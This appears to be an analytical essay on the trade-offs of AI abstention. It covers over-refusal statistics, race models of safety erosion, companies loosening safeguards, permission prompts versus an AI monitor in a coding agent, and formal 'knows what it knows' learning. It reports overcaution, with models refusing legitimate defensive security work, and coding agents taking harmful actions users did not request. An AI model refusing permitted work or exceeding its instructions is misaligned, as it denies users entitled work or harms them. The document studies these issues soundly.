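Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned their authorization or their role as defenders, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to treat such statements as a trick because attackers often make false ones.

Refusals depended more on the overall meaning of a prompt than on individual words such as "exploit". Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models refuse whatever is close to harmful content. Full conservatism is almost the reverse, since it refuses whatever is far from approved content, so it would make different mistakes. It would probably allow malware analysis, which is a routine task with plenty of examples, and would be more likely to stop a new kind of defense.

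A company can also pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this did not happen in 95% of cases, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The other 5% includes requests that the safeguards were right to divert, so it is not a rate of wrongful refusals. An average over all users can also hide a much larger loss for a few of them. If biologists sent 4% of all requests, the safeguards could divert all of the biologists' requests without exceeding 5% overall.

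In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still blocked virology and toxicology and, according to Forkast, molecular and drug design.

Anthropic's own tests give a rough idea of what users lose when they get a weaker model. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two models designed small proteins to attach to particular targets, an early step in developing some drugs. When each model worked on all its targets at once, 26.7% of the designs from the stronger model, Mythos Preview, attached successfully. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 22.6%, about 85% as high. Only Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, a difficult target involved in inflammation. Fable 5 is newer than both models, so the loss from diverting its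 users may be larger.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Abstention matters less when someone can easily check an unfamiliar result before relying on it. In mathematics, a program called Lean can do much of the checking. A person or an AI writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the program verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. It applies the same rules to every proof, however unfamiliar, so nobody has to measure how similar the proof is to earlier work.

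AI systems used Lean in this way for VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Roughly, the conjecture is that some polynomials with short descriptions cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The main example is the permanent of a matrix, whose formula differs from that of the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent.

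An internal version of Claude proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, in a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026). OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean (新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). The proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had mastered (张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

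Full conservatism would have ruled out such a proof. With Lean, a system can try many unfamiliar ideas, because a failed one wastes only computing time. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct. The system can use Lean to discard the 999 bad proofs and present only the one that passes, so a mathematician doesn't have to search for it. For proofs in its formal language, Lean comes close to the ideal selector that Rabanser and Papernot use as a benchmark, because it separates right answers from wrong ones directly, whether or not they are familiar.

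Lean can't check that a theorem in its formal language means the same thing as the claim in the paper, as 新智元 points out. If a definition is wrong, Lean may verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This could easily happen with the permanent. In some number systems 1 + 1 equals 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to calculate. A proof that covers those systems needs a different polynomial. A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the whole proof. If the definitions and statement took up 500 of Claude's 73,000 lines, they would be less than 1% of the text.

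Lean also checks only whether a result is true, not whether it is safe to publish or use. It would accept a correct proof that a widely used encryption method is easy to break, even though that proof could do a lot of damage.

### When checking takes a laboratory

Anthropic observes that most of the recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. Verification is slower in biology. In Anthropic's protein experiment, the two models could design candidates in one or two days, but confirming in a laboratory that a design works still takes weeks.

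The experiment nevertheless shows why testing unfamiliar designs can be worthwhile. Anthropic told the models to make their designs original, so a strict novelty rule would have blocked much of the work. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs, and 354 of them (27%) attached to their targets. The other 73% failed, but a failed design wastes little more than the test. Under the earlier rule, which compares p × h with (1 − p) × v, refusing would be better only if a failure did more than 0.37 times as much harm as a success did good.

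Unfamiliar targets were harder. The models produced only three designs that attached to BBF-14, an artificial protein that researchers use as a benchmark because nothing like it exists in nature, and none attached tightly. Novelty doesn't fully explain the failures, since none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a common laboratory protein, was a confirmed success. That is probably because the protein's smooth surface leaves little to attach to.

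A test for attachment also leaves open most of the important questions about a drug. A protein can attach tightly to its target and still be poisonous, and Anthropic describes a tight fit as only the first step toward a drug. Each further question needs its own test, and some tests are dangerous. Checking can't replace abstention when the only way to find out whether a new virus spreads between people is to expose people to it.

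In September 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery of an enzyme system, but it was unclear which test to run on it. Its agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and sent people 19 reports. One described an enzyme from viruses that infect bacteria, with a long series of DNA repeats next to its gene. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

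The agents found the enzyme because they paid attention to something atypical. One of them noticed the repeats while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, then counted them and searched the literature for similar systems. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss oddities that those features don't cover. A system that skipped every atypical sequence would have been useless for this kind of search. CRISPR itself was first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

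The finding's novelty is disputed. One expert, from the University of Copenhagen, said that it matched work his group had shared with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If the expert is right, the case is weaker evidence that AI can make original discoveries, but the repeats were still the kind of oddity that a novelty rule would exclude.

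Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin notes that Anthropic's scientists had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. When Anthropic last updated its post, on October 28, the summary still described the enzyme's function as unknown. Lean can check a proof given only the statement and the proof, but a biologist with a new enzyme has to guess what it might do and then design an experiment to test each guess.

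The search carried little risk, since the agents only read DNA sequences and wrote reports, and people decided what to do in the laboratory. A developer could let a system look at anything, however unfamiliar, and require permission only before it acts on what it finds. But people would still have a lot to check. If each of the 19 reports took four weeks to test, a laboratory that tested them one at a time would need almost a year and a half to check less than a day of the agents' work.

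## Competitive pressure to loosen or drop the rule

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer. Under full conservatism, the tax is mostly work that the system could do but refuses. A company could decide to accept that loss if it had no competitors, but otherwise it may lose customers to a system that refuses less.

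When a system refuses a task, the user does it by hand or tries a rival's system. The developer loses the customer only if some rival will do the task, so a company loses far fewer customers when every company follows the rule than when it follows the rule alone. Users who switch also tend to move more than the refused task. A chemist who needs another company's system for the unfamiliar tenth of the work may well move the other nine tenths there too, because one system is easier to manage than two. The developer then loses a larger share of its revenue than the share of tasks its system refuses. This leaves less money for computers and researchers, so its next model suffers as well, and sooner or later someone in the company proposes relaxing the rule a little.

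The proposal is hard to resist because people can see the refusals but not the accidents they prevent. Suppose a rule blocks 35 of every 100 tasks and prevents one accident per 1,000 tasks. A manager who tries 500 tasks without the rule will see about 175 more of them completed, with a 61% chance of no accidents. The trial would then look like a success, and the company could run another the next time it wants to relax a rule.

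### When dropping the rule pays

A simple calculation shows how much usefulness a developer must lose before it drops a safeguard. Suppose a system that refuses all unfamiliar situations completes 60% of its tasks, and one that acts in them without restriction completes 95%. Each completed task is worth 1 to the developer. The unrestricted system also has a 0.1% chance per task of an accident that the refusing system avoids.

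Over 1,000 tasks, dropping the rule gains 350 completed tasks and causes one accident on average. It therefore pays unless an accident costs the developer more than 350. Now suppose ambiguity-based deferral is just as safe and reaches 85% coverage, because it can act on unfamiliar cases where its hypotheses agree. Dropping that safeguard gains only 100 tasks per 1,000, so the developer should keep it if an accident costs more than 100. (This ignores the cost of answering the system's questions, and also the extra tasks that it finishes once someone has answered.)

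Whether a developer keeps a safeguard depends on what an accident would cost the developer, which may be far less than what it would cost everyone. If an accident does 1,000 worth of damage, society is better off with either safeguard than with none. But if the developer bears only a fifth of the damage, an accident costs it 200. It will then drop full conservatism and keep deferral, because an accident cost between 100 and 350 justifies the cheaper safeguard but not the more expensive one.

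Competition raises both thresholds. If a third of customers leave the refusing system for a rival, it completes 400 tasks for every 1,000 it would otherwise receive, and the developer gains by dropping the rule unless the loss from an accident exceeds 550. If a tenth of customers leave the deferring system, its threshold rises from 100 to 185. The developer in the example would still keep deferral, but by a narrow margin.

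### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far this kind of pressure could go when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The AI works as it should with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

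In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 for building a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a successful AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose each of n teams has safety level s and enmity e towards its rivals. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e on average. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that number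 is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
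|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams increases the risk. Adding teams also increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, extra teams reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is known, the leader always wins, but its safety level is only the size of its lead divided by the enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes almost no precautions.

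Leading AI companies can compare their models with their rivals' on the Intelligence Index, an overall ranking published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, 2026, only one or two points ahead of its closest rivals, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Three weeks later it was behind three other models, including Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports. With leads this small, a safeguard that lowered a model's score by even a few points would also lower its rank.

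In the model, a safeguard that sacrifices less usefulness also reduces the chance of disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Halving the score a team loses by being completely safe has the same effect in the formulas as doubling µ. In the payoff example, deferral loses 10 points of coverage instead of 35. If a team's score falls in proportion to lost coverage, µ rises from 1 to 3.5. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 30% if no team's capability is known, and from 83% to 49% if every team's capability is known. That is a big improvement, though a 49% chance of disaster is still terrible.

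Some of these assumptions fit the sale of AI services poorly. The model has one race and one winner, whereas companies sell millions of tasks and can tighten a rule after an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. This assumption removes much of the reason for caution, because a careful team suffers as much from a careless rival's disaster as from its own.

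*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes that idea further. In its model, companies race as if the catastrophe did not exist, however large it is, because holding back doesn't protect a company from a catastrophe that its rival causes. By contrast, in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, as summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace, which is in tension with the earlier result that ignorance is safest. Competition can weaken safety in all of these models, but together they don't establish whether secrecy or a greater danger would make the problem worse.

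### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own policies contain some direct evidence of this pressure, though none of it concerns a rule against unfamiliar cases. The policies set safeguards for models with particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so they show how companies treat burdensome safeguards in general.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it says "we cannot commit to following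 them unilaterally."

Anthropic's explanation is close to the race model. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company called this a collective action problem and said that the situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

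In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it had put in place at a reasonable cost, but gave up a promise about more expensive safeguards in the future. This fits the payoff example fairly well.

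The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong protections, in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. Both conditions remove the competitive cost of waiting. They leave out the situation in the race model, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless. (By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.)

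The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments with the change, and that some now consider safety commitments from any lab worthless. If they are right, a company's promise to keep a refusal rule would do little to persuade its rivals to keep theirs.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

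That last condition limits how far a company can loosen its safeguards. If a company scores 90 on some scale of safeguards and a rival releases a model that scores 40, the company could go down to 41 but no further. Two companies that both followed such a clause could not push each other to keep loosening, because the less protective one would not be allowed to loosen anything. But if a third company that promised nothing released a model with weak safeguards, both could drop to just above its level. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected to feel this pressure, but not that it ever gave in to it.

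### Users who approve everything

Users can loosen a safeguard even if the developer doesn't. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that it prevents people from starting a large task and walking away.

Many users stopped paying attention to permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and almost all of those rules allowed any or nearly any command.

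A 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which part of their behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the prompts showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people whose own work is at risk might reject more dangerous commands.

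These prompts appeared for both routine and unusual actions, whereas a novelty rule would stop only the unusual ones. A user who saw fewer prompts might read them more carefully. Anthropic's data weakly supports this, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of the individual requests. But if a capable system's work consists mostly of unfamiliar steps, a novelty rule that asks for permission would also produce a great many prompts.

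Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. At companies that adopted auto mode, its users also submitted about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have been the first to switch it on.

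Anthropic sells the product and designed most of these tests, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. In this case, pressure for convenience led to a rule that interrupts people less and probably protects them better, which was possible because asking about everything was already a bad safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

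### Does the market reward guessing?

A language model that doesn't know a fact can say so or guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis' test of this, which had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers and mostly admits ignorance on the other 16. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

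The rates for four leading models in October and November 2026 varied enormously:

| Model | Guessing rate | Score on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 50 (October) |

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed the most of the four and ranked second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Argon guessed the least and scored lowest. Carbon and Opus 5.5 had almost the same overall score, although one guessed more than four times as often as the other. Four models are too few to show that guessing helps, but they do show that a company can get near the top of the ranking with a model that guesses a lot.

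The ranking does penalize guessing a little. The knowledge test is one of nine in the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The test's net score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely than not to be right. If a test counted only right answers, a model would maximize its score by guessing every time.

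Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which with a guessing rate of 50% implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Carbon answered only about 59% correctly but scored higher, at 54, because it guessed less. If Opus had guessed as rarely as Carbon, its net score would have been about 61. With nine equally weighted tests, that would add about 1.5 points to its overall score, enough to pass Carbon. In a ranking this close, learning to abstain could move a model up a place or two, but a company could easily gain as much by improving its model's coding.

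OpenAI has reduced its models' guessing. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, with no loss of accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Those figures come from an older set of questions, so the later figure of 59% does not necessarily mean that the problem got worse. Google's Argon also improved partly because it hallucinated less, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

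Users may also dislike a model that ranks well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative despite its intelligence, largely because it was bad at working out what users wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make its models nice to work with. Those complaints are about judgment more than guessing, but they suggest that users notice when a high-scoring model is unreliable, so they seem to tolerate guessing more than they reward it.

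All this evidence is about abstention on factual questions, which is easier to encourage than abstention on unfamiliar work. Users lose nothing when a model says "I don't know" instead of inventing a date they couldn't have relied on, but they may lose a new experiment if the model declines to attempt it.

### Reasons to keep a costly safeguard

Some customers will pay for reliability. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, on a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with a significant invented claim, even if it meets every other requirement. For a buyer with that standard, a system that completes 95% of its tasks but occasionally invents claims could be worth less than one that completes 85% and never does.

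Buyers can only reward safety that they can observe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who share a market in proportion to their speed. A developer who ignores precautions moves faster but earns nothing if caught. If it is twice as fast as a careful rival, it takes two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions themselves, ignoring them is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 25%. Independent tests and public reports of accidents raise that chance. Buyers have no track record from which to judge the risk of an accident so rare that it has not happened yet, however bad it would be.

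Liability makes the developer pay for more of the damage. In the earlier example, an accident did 1,000 worth of damage and the developer paid for a fifth of it. If courts raised that share to 40%, an accident would cost the developer 400. That is above the original threshold of 350, so even full conservatism would be worth keeping, but it is below the threshold of 550 that applies when a third of the customers leave. A company also can't pay more than it has, so liability gives too little protection against the largest disasters.

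If the law required every company to be equally careful, none could attract customers by being less careful. Existing rules require much less. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can comply and still loosen its safeguards, although others may notice more easily. Anthropic's policy recommends going further by having outside bodies judge whether each developer has made an adequate case for safety.

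Companies sometimes copy one another's safeguards even when no law requires it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. In the 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. This kind of imitation favors cheap safeguards, which is another reason the size of the tax matters.

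A safeguard is also easier to keep if it only weakens a skill that few customers use. Suppose a company removes cyberattack material from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model then scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the company's previous model scored 30%, the new model loses only a sixth of the improvement, and customers who never use the skill lose nothing. The 35 points lost to full conservatism would come from the unfamiliar work that customers most want a capable system to do.

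## Deferring only where plausible hypotheses disagree

The payoff example in the previous section assumed that ambiguity-based deferral is as safe as full conservatism and still completes 85% of tasks. A real system could be much less safe or complete far fewer tasks, depending mainly on which hypotheses it considers.

In *Knows What It Knows* (2008), Li, Littman and Walsh describe a formal version of the policy, which they call KWIK learning after the initials of the title. Its simplest form has four steps:

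1. Start with a set of candidate rules and delete those that conflict with the training examples.
2. When a new case arrives, work out the answer that each remaining rule gives.
3. If the answers are all the same, give that answer. Otherwise say "I don't know" and ask for the right one.
4. Delete every rule that the reply refutes, and wait for the next case.

In KWIK learning, a single wrong answer counts as complete failure, and the learner must keep its questions below a fixed limit. New cases can come from anywhere, even from an opponent who picks the hardest ones. KWIK learning therefore doesn't need to measure how familiar a case is, which makes it a natural alternative to refusing unfamiliar cases.

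The table applies it to the first three rules from the earlier number example, all of which fit the seven answers.

| New number | Odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | accepts |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | asks |
| 23 | yes | no | no | asks |
| 1,000 | no | no | no | rejects |

The system rejects 1,000 without asking, even though that is about 36 times the largest number in the examples. If the user replies that 9 does not belong, only the primes rule remains and the system has no more questions to ask. If 9 does belong, the system eliminates the primes rule and needs at most one more question, about a number such as 23. Two questions are always enough for three rules, because each reply eliminates at least one rule.

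### One more rule

The fourth rule in the earlier example accepted only 3, 5, 13 and 19. Once the system considers that rule, the rules no longer agree about 7, so the system has to ask about 7 as well as 9 and 23. It can still reject 1,000 without asking, but it can't accept any new number. A system that makes things and defers in this way would refuse every new design until someone approved it.

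Adding a fourth rule barely reduces coverage. With three rules, the system can settle 57 of the numbers from 1 to 100, namely the 50 even numbers and seven primes. With four rules, it can settle 54. It loses 7, 11 and 17, which were the only new numbers it could accept.

If the bare list is the only rule of its kind, the damage is temporary, because a single yes for 7 rules it out. But a system that considers this list will probably also consider the same list with 7 added, which fits the new answer and excludes 11. A yes for 11 still leaves a longer list, and so on. In the extreme case, the system considers every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100. About 10²⁸ of those sets fit the seven examples, and exactly half of them contain any given new number. The answer for one number then gives no information about the others, so the system has to ask about all 93. This is stricter than full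 conservatism, which would answer for numbers close to the examples.

So a deferring system can accept new cases only if its designer leaves some rules out, and leaving out the wrong one causes mistakes. If the user meant just those four numbers, the system with three rules wrongly accepts 7 without asking. The examples give the designer no reason to leave out the bare list, since the earlier arithmetic showed that they favor it. Both the system's ability to accept new cases and its accuracy therefore depend on which hypotheses the designer counts as "plausible".

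The same difficulty affects agents that act over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn.

### Answers far from the examples

With a well-chosen set of possible rules, a learner can answer questions about cases unlike any it has seen. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar whose regulars include a troublemaker and a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups of guests, but only 380 ways to assign the two roles. The owner therefore has to say "I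 don't know" at most 379 times, and will then be right about every group, including the vast majority that have never come in together.

This can work even with infinitely many hypotheses. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the cost of using a road is a weighted sum of three features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. A road with one unit of each feature costs 3, and a road with one unit of only the first costs 1. Any weights that fit those two facts give a cost of 2 for a road with one unit each of the second and third features, so the learner can answer without having seen such a road. It can't work out the cost of a road with only the third feature, so it has to ask. This kind of learner needs at most one question per feature.

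That is much better than a novelty rule. In the earlier example of experiments with 500 independent features, a system that abstained whenever any feature was unusual refused more than 99% of them. If the result were a weighted sum of those features, a KWIK learner could predict the result of every possible experiment after at most 500 questions.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, use similar algebra to translate English questions into database queries. Once trained on translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", their system can work out "area of Ohio" by adding the last two and subtracting the first. It answers only if every translation scheme that fits the training data gives the same result. There are infinitely many such schemes, but the system only has to compare two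 suitably random ones, because if any of the schemes disagree about a question, those two will too, with probability 1.

Khani and colleagues trained the system on 600 questions about American geography and tested it on another 280. It produced a complete query for 59% of the test questions, or about 165, all of them correct. The best system at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%, which would mean about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Deferring lost about 90 right answers to avoid 25 errors, so on these figures it was worthwhile only if an error did more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Khani and colleagues say the numbers are not quite comparable because the other methods used more hand-designed features. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with the cautious system certifying the answers it can and people handling the rest.

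Making no errors in 165 answers is a good result, but it is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%. The perfect score is more surprising because real English violated the assumptions behind the guarantee. For example, "largest" means "longest" for a river and "biggest" for a city. Khani and colleagues dealt with this by translating pairs of words instead of single words. They also merged two database terms and removed training examples that didn't fit. People who knew the subject had therefore adjusted the set of hypotheses to suit it, which is much harder for a subject that nobody understands yet.

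### The price of never making a mistake

With 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is true, the basic KWIK method may have to ask 1,023 questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds is explosive, and each hypothesis names a different one. For any untested compound, one hypothesis predicts an explosion and the others predict none. The system has to ask, and if the compound is safe, the answer rules out only one hypothesis.

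A system that starts with 1,024 hypotheses and follows the majority of those remaining never has to ask and makes at most 10 mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, and halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. In the compounds example, majority voting makes only one mistake, but that mistake is calling the explosive compound safe.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) uses a similar search for a single positive case to argue that KWIK's demand for certainty is "excessively strong". That complaint is fair when missing the rare case does little harm, as with a misfiled document, but much less fair when the rare case is a bomb. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains the difference in terms of penalties. KWIK is roughly what a learner should do if the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for asking a question is finite.

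Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), study the case in between, where a learner may make a fixed number of mistakes and tries to ask as few questions as possible. If one mistake is allowed, the system can follow the majority when fewer than 32 hypotheses disagree with it, and ask otherwise. Each question then eliminates at least 32 of the 1,024 hypotheses, so the system asks at most 32 questions before its first mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and the basic method can finish with at most 30 more questions. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the maximum total to about 45.

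| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed for 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 3 | about 23 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake eliminates almost all of the questions. If each question takes an expert 15 minutes, allowing one mistake saves about 245 hours of work, and allowing a second saves less than four more. A developer should therefore consider allowing one mistake if it would do less harm than losing 245 hours of an expert's time, but would rarely have much reason to allow several.

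The developer can't choose which mistake to allow. Mistakes happen when only a small minority of the system's hypotheses disagree with the rest, and a hypothesis that predicts a rare disaster will usually be in the minority. In the example with 1,024 compounds, the one permitted mistake is again the explosion.

Sayedi and colleagues also assume that the system learns the right answer after every prediction. If nobody notices a mistake, the system deletes no hypotheses and can make the same mistake again. A KWIK learner doesn't need this feedback because it learns only from the questions it asks. Some of the savings in the table therefore come from free information that a real laboratory would have to pay for.

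A learner can sometimes avoid asking many questions if it is allowed to make harmless mistakes. Suppose a device is acceptable only if it meets certain requirements on a list of 40, but the learner doesn't know which ones count. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions to learn this type of rule from a list of n requirements, which is about a million for 40. A learner that instead rejects any device it is unsure about wrongly rejects at most 41 acceptable devices and never approves a bad one.

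That learner is close to Yudkowsky's conservative concept, since it starts with the narrowest rule and broadens it only when it has to. It does well because one kind of error is harmless and someone tells it about each good device it rejected. But it depends on the right rule being a list of requirements. If a good device could fail one requirement and make up for it elsewhere, the learner could approve bad ones.

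All of these counts also assume that replies are reliable. If the system asks about a process that works only some of the time, one reply is weak evidence. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence can take 738 replies. When the answer is a weighted sum of d features and the replies are noisy, the upper bound on the number of questions rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴, where ε is the error people will tolerate. With 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 10 million instead of 10, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A practical system might need far fewer.

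### How much a system can answer without errors

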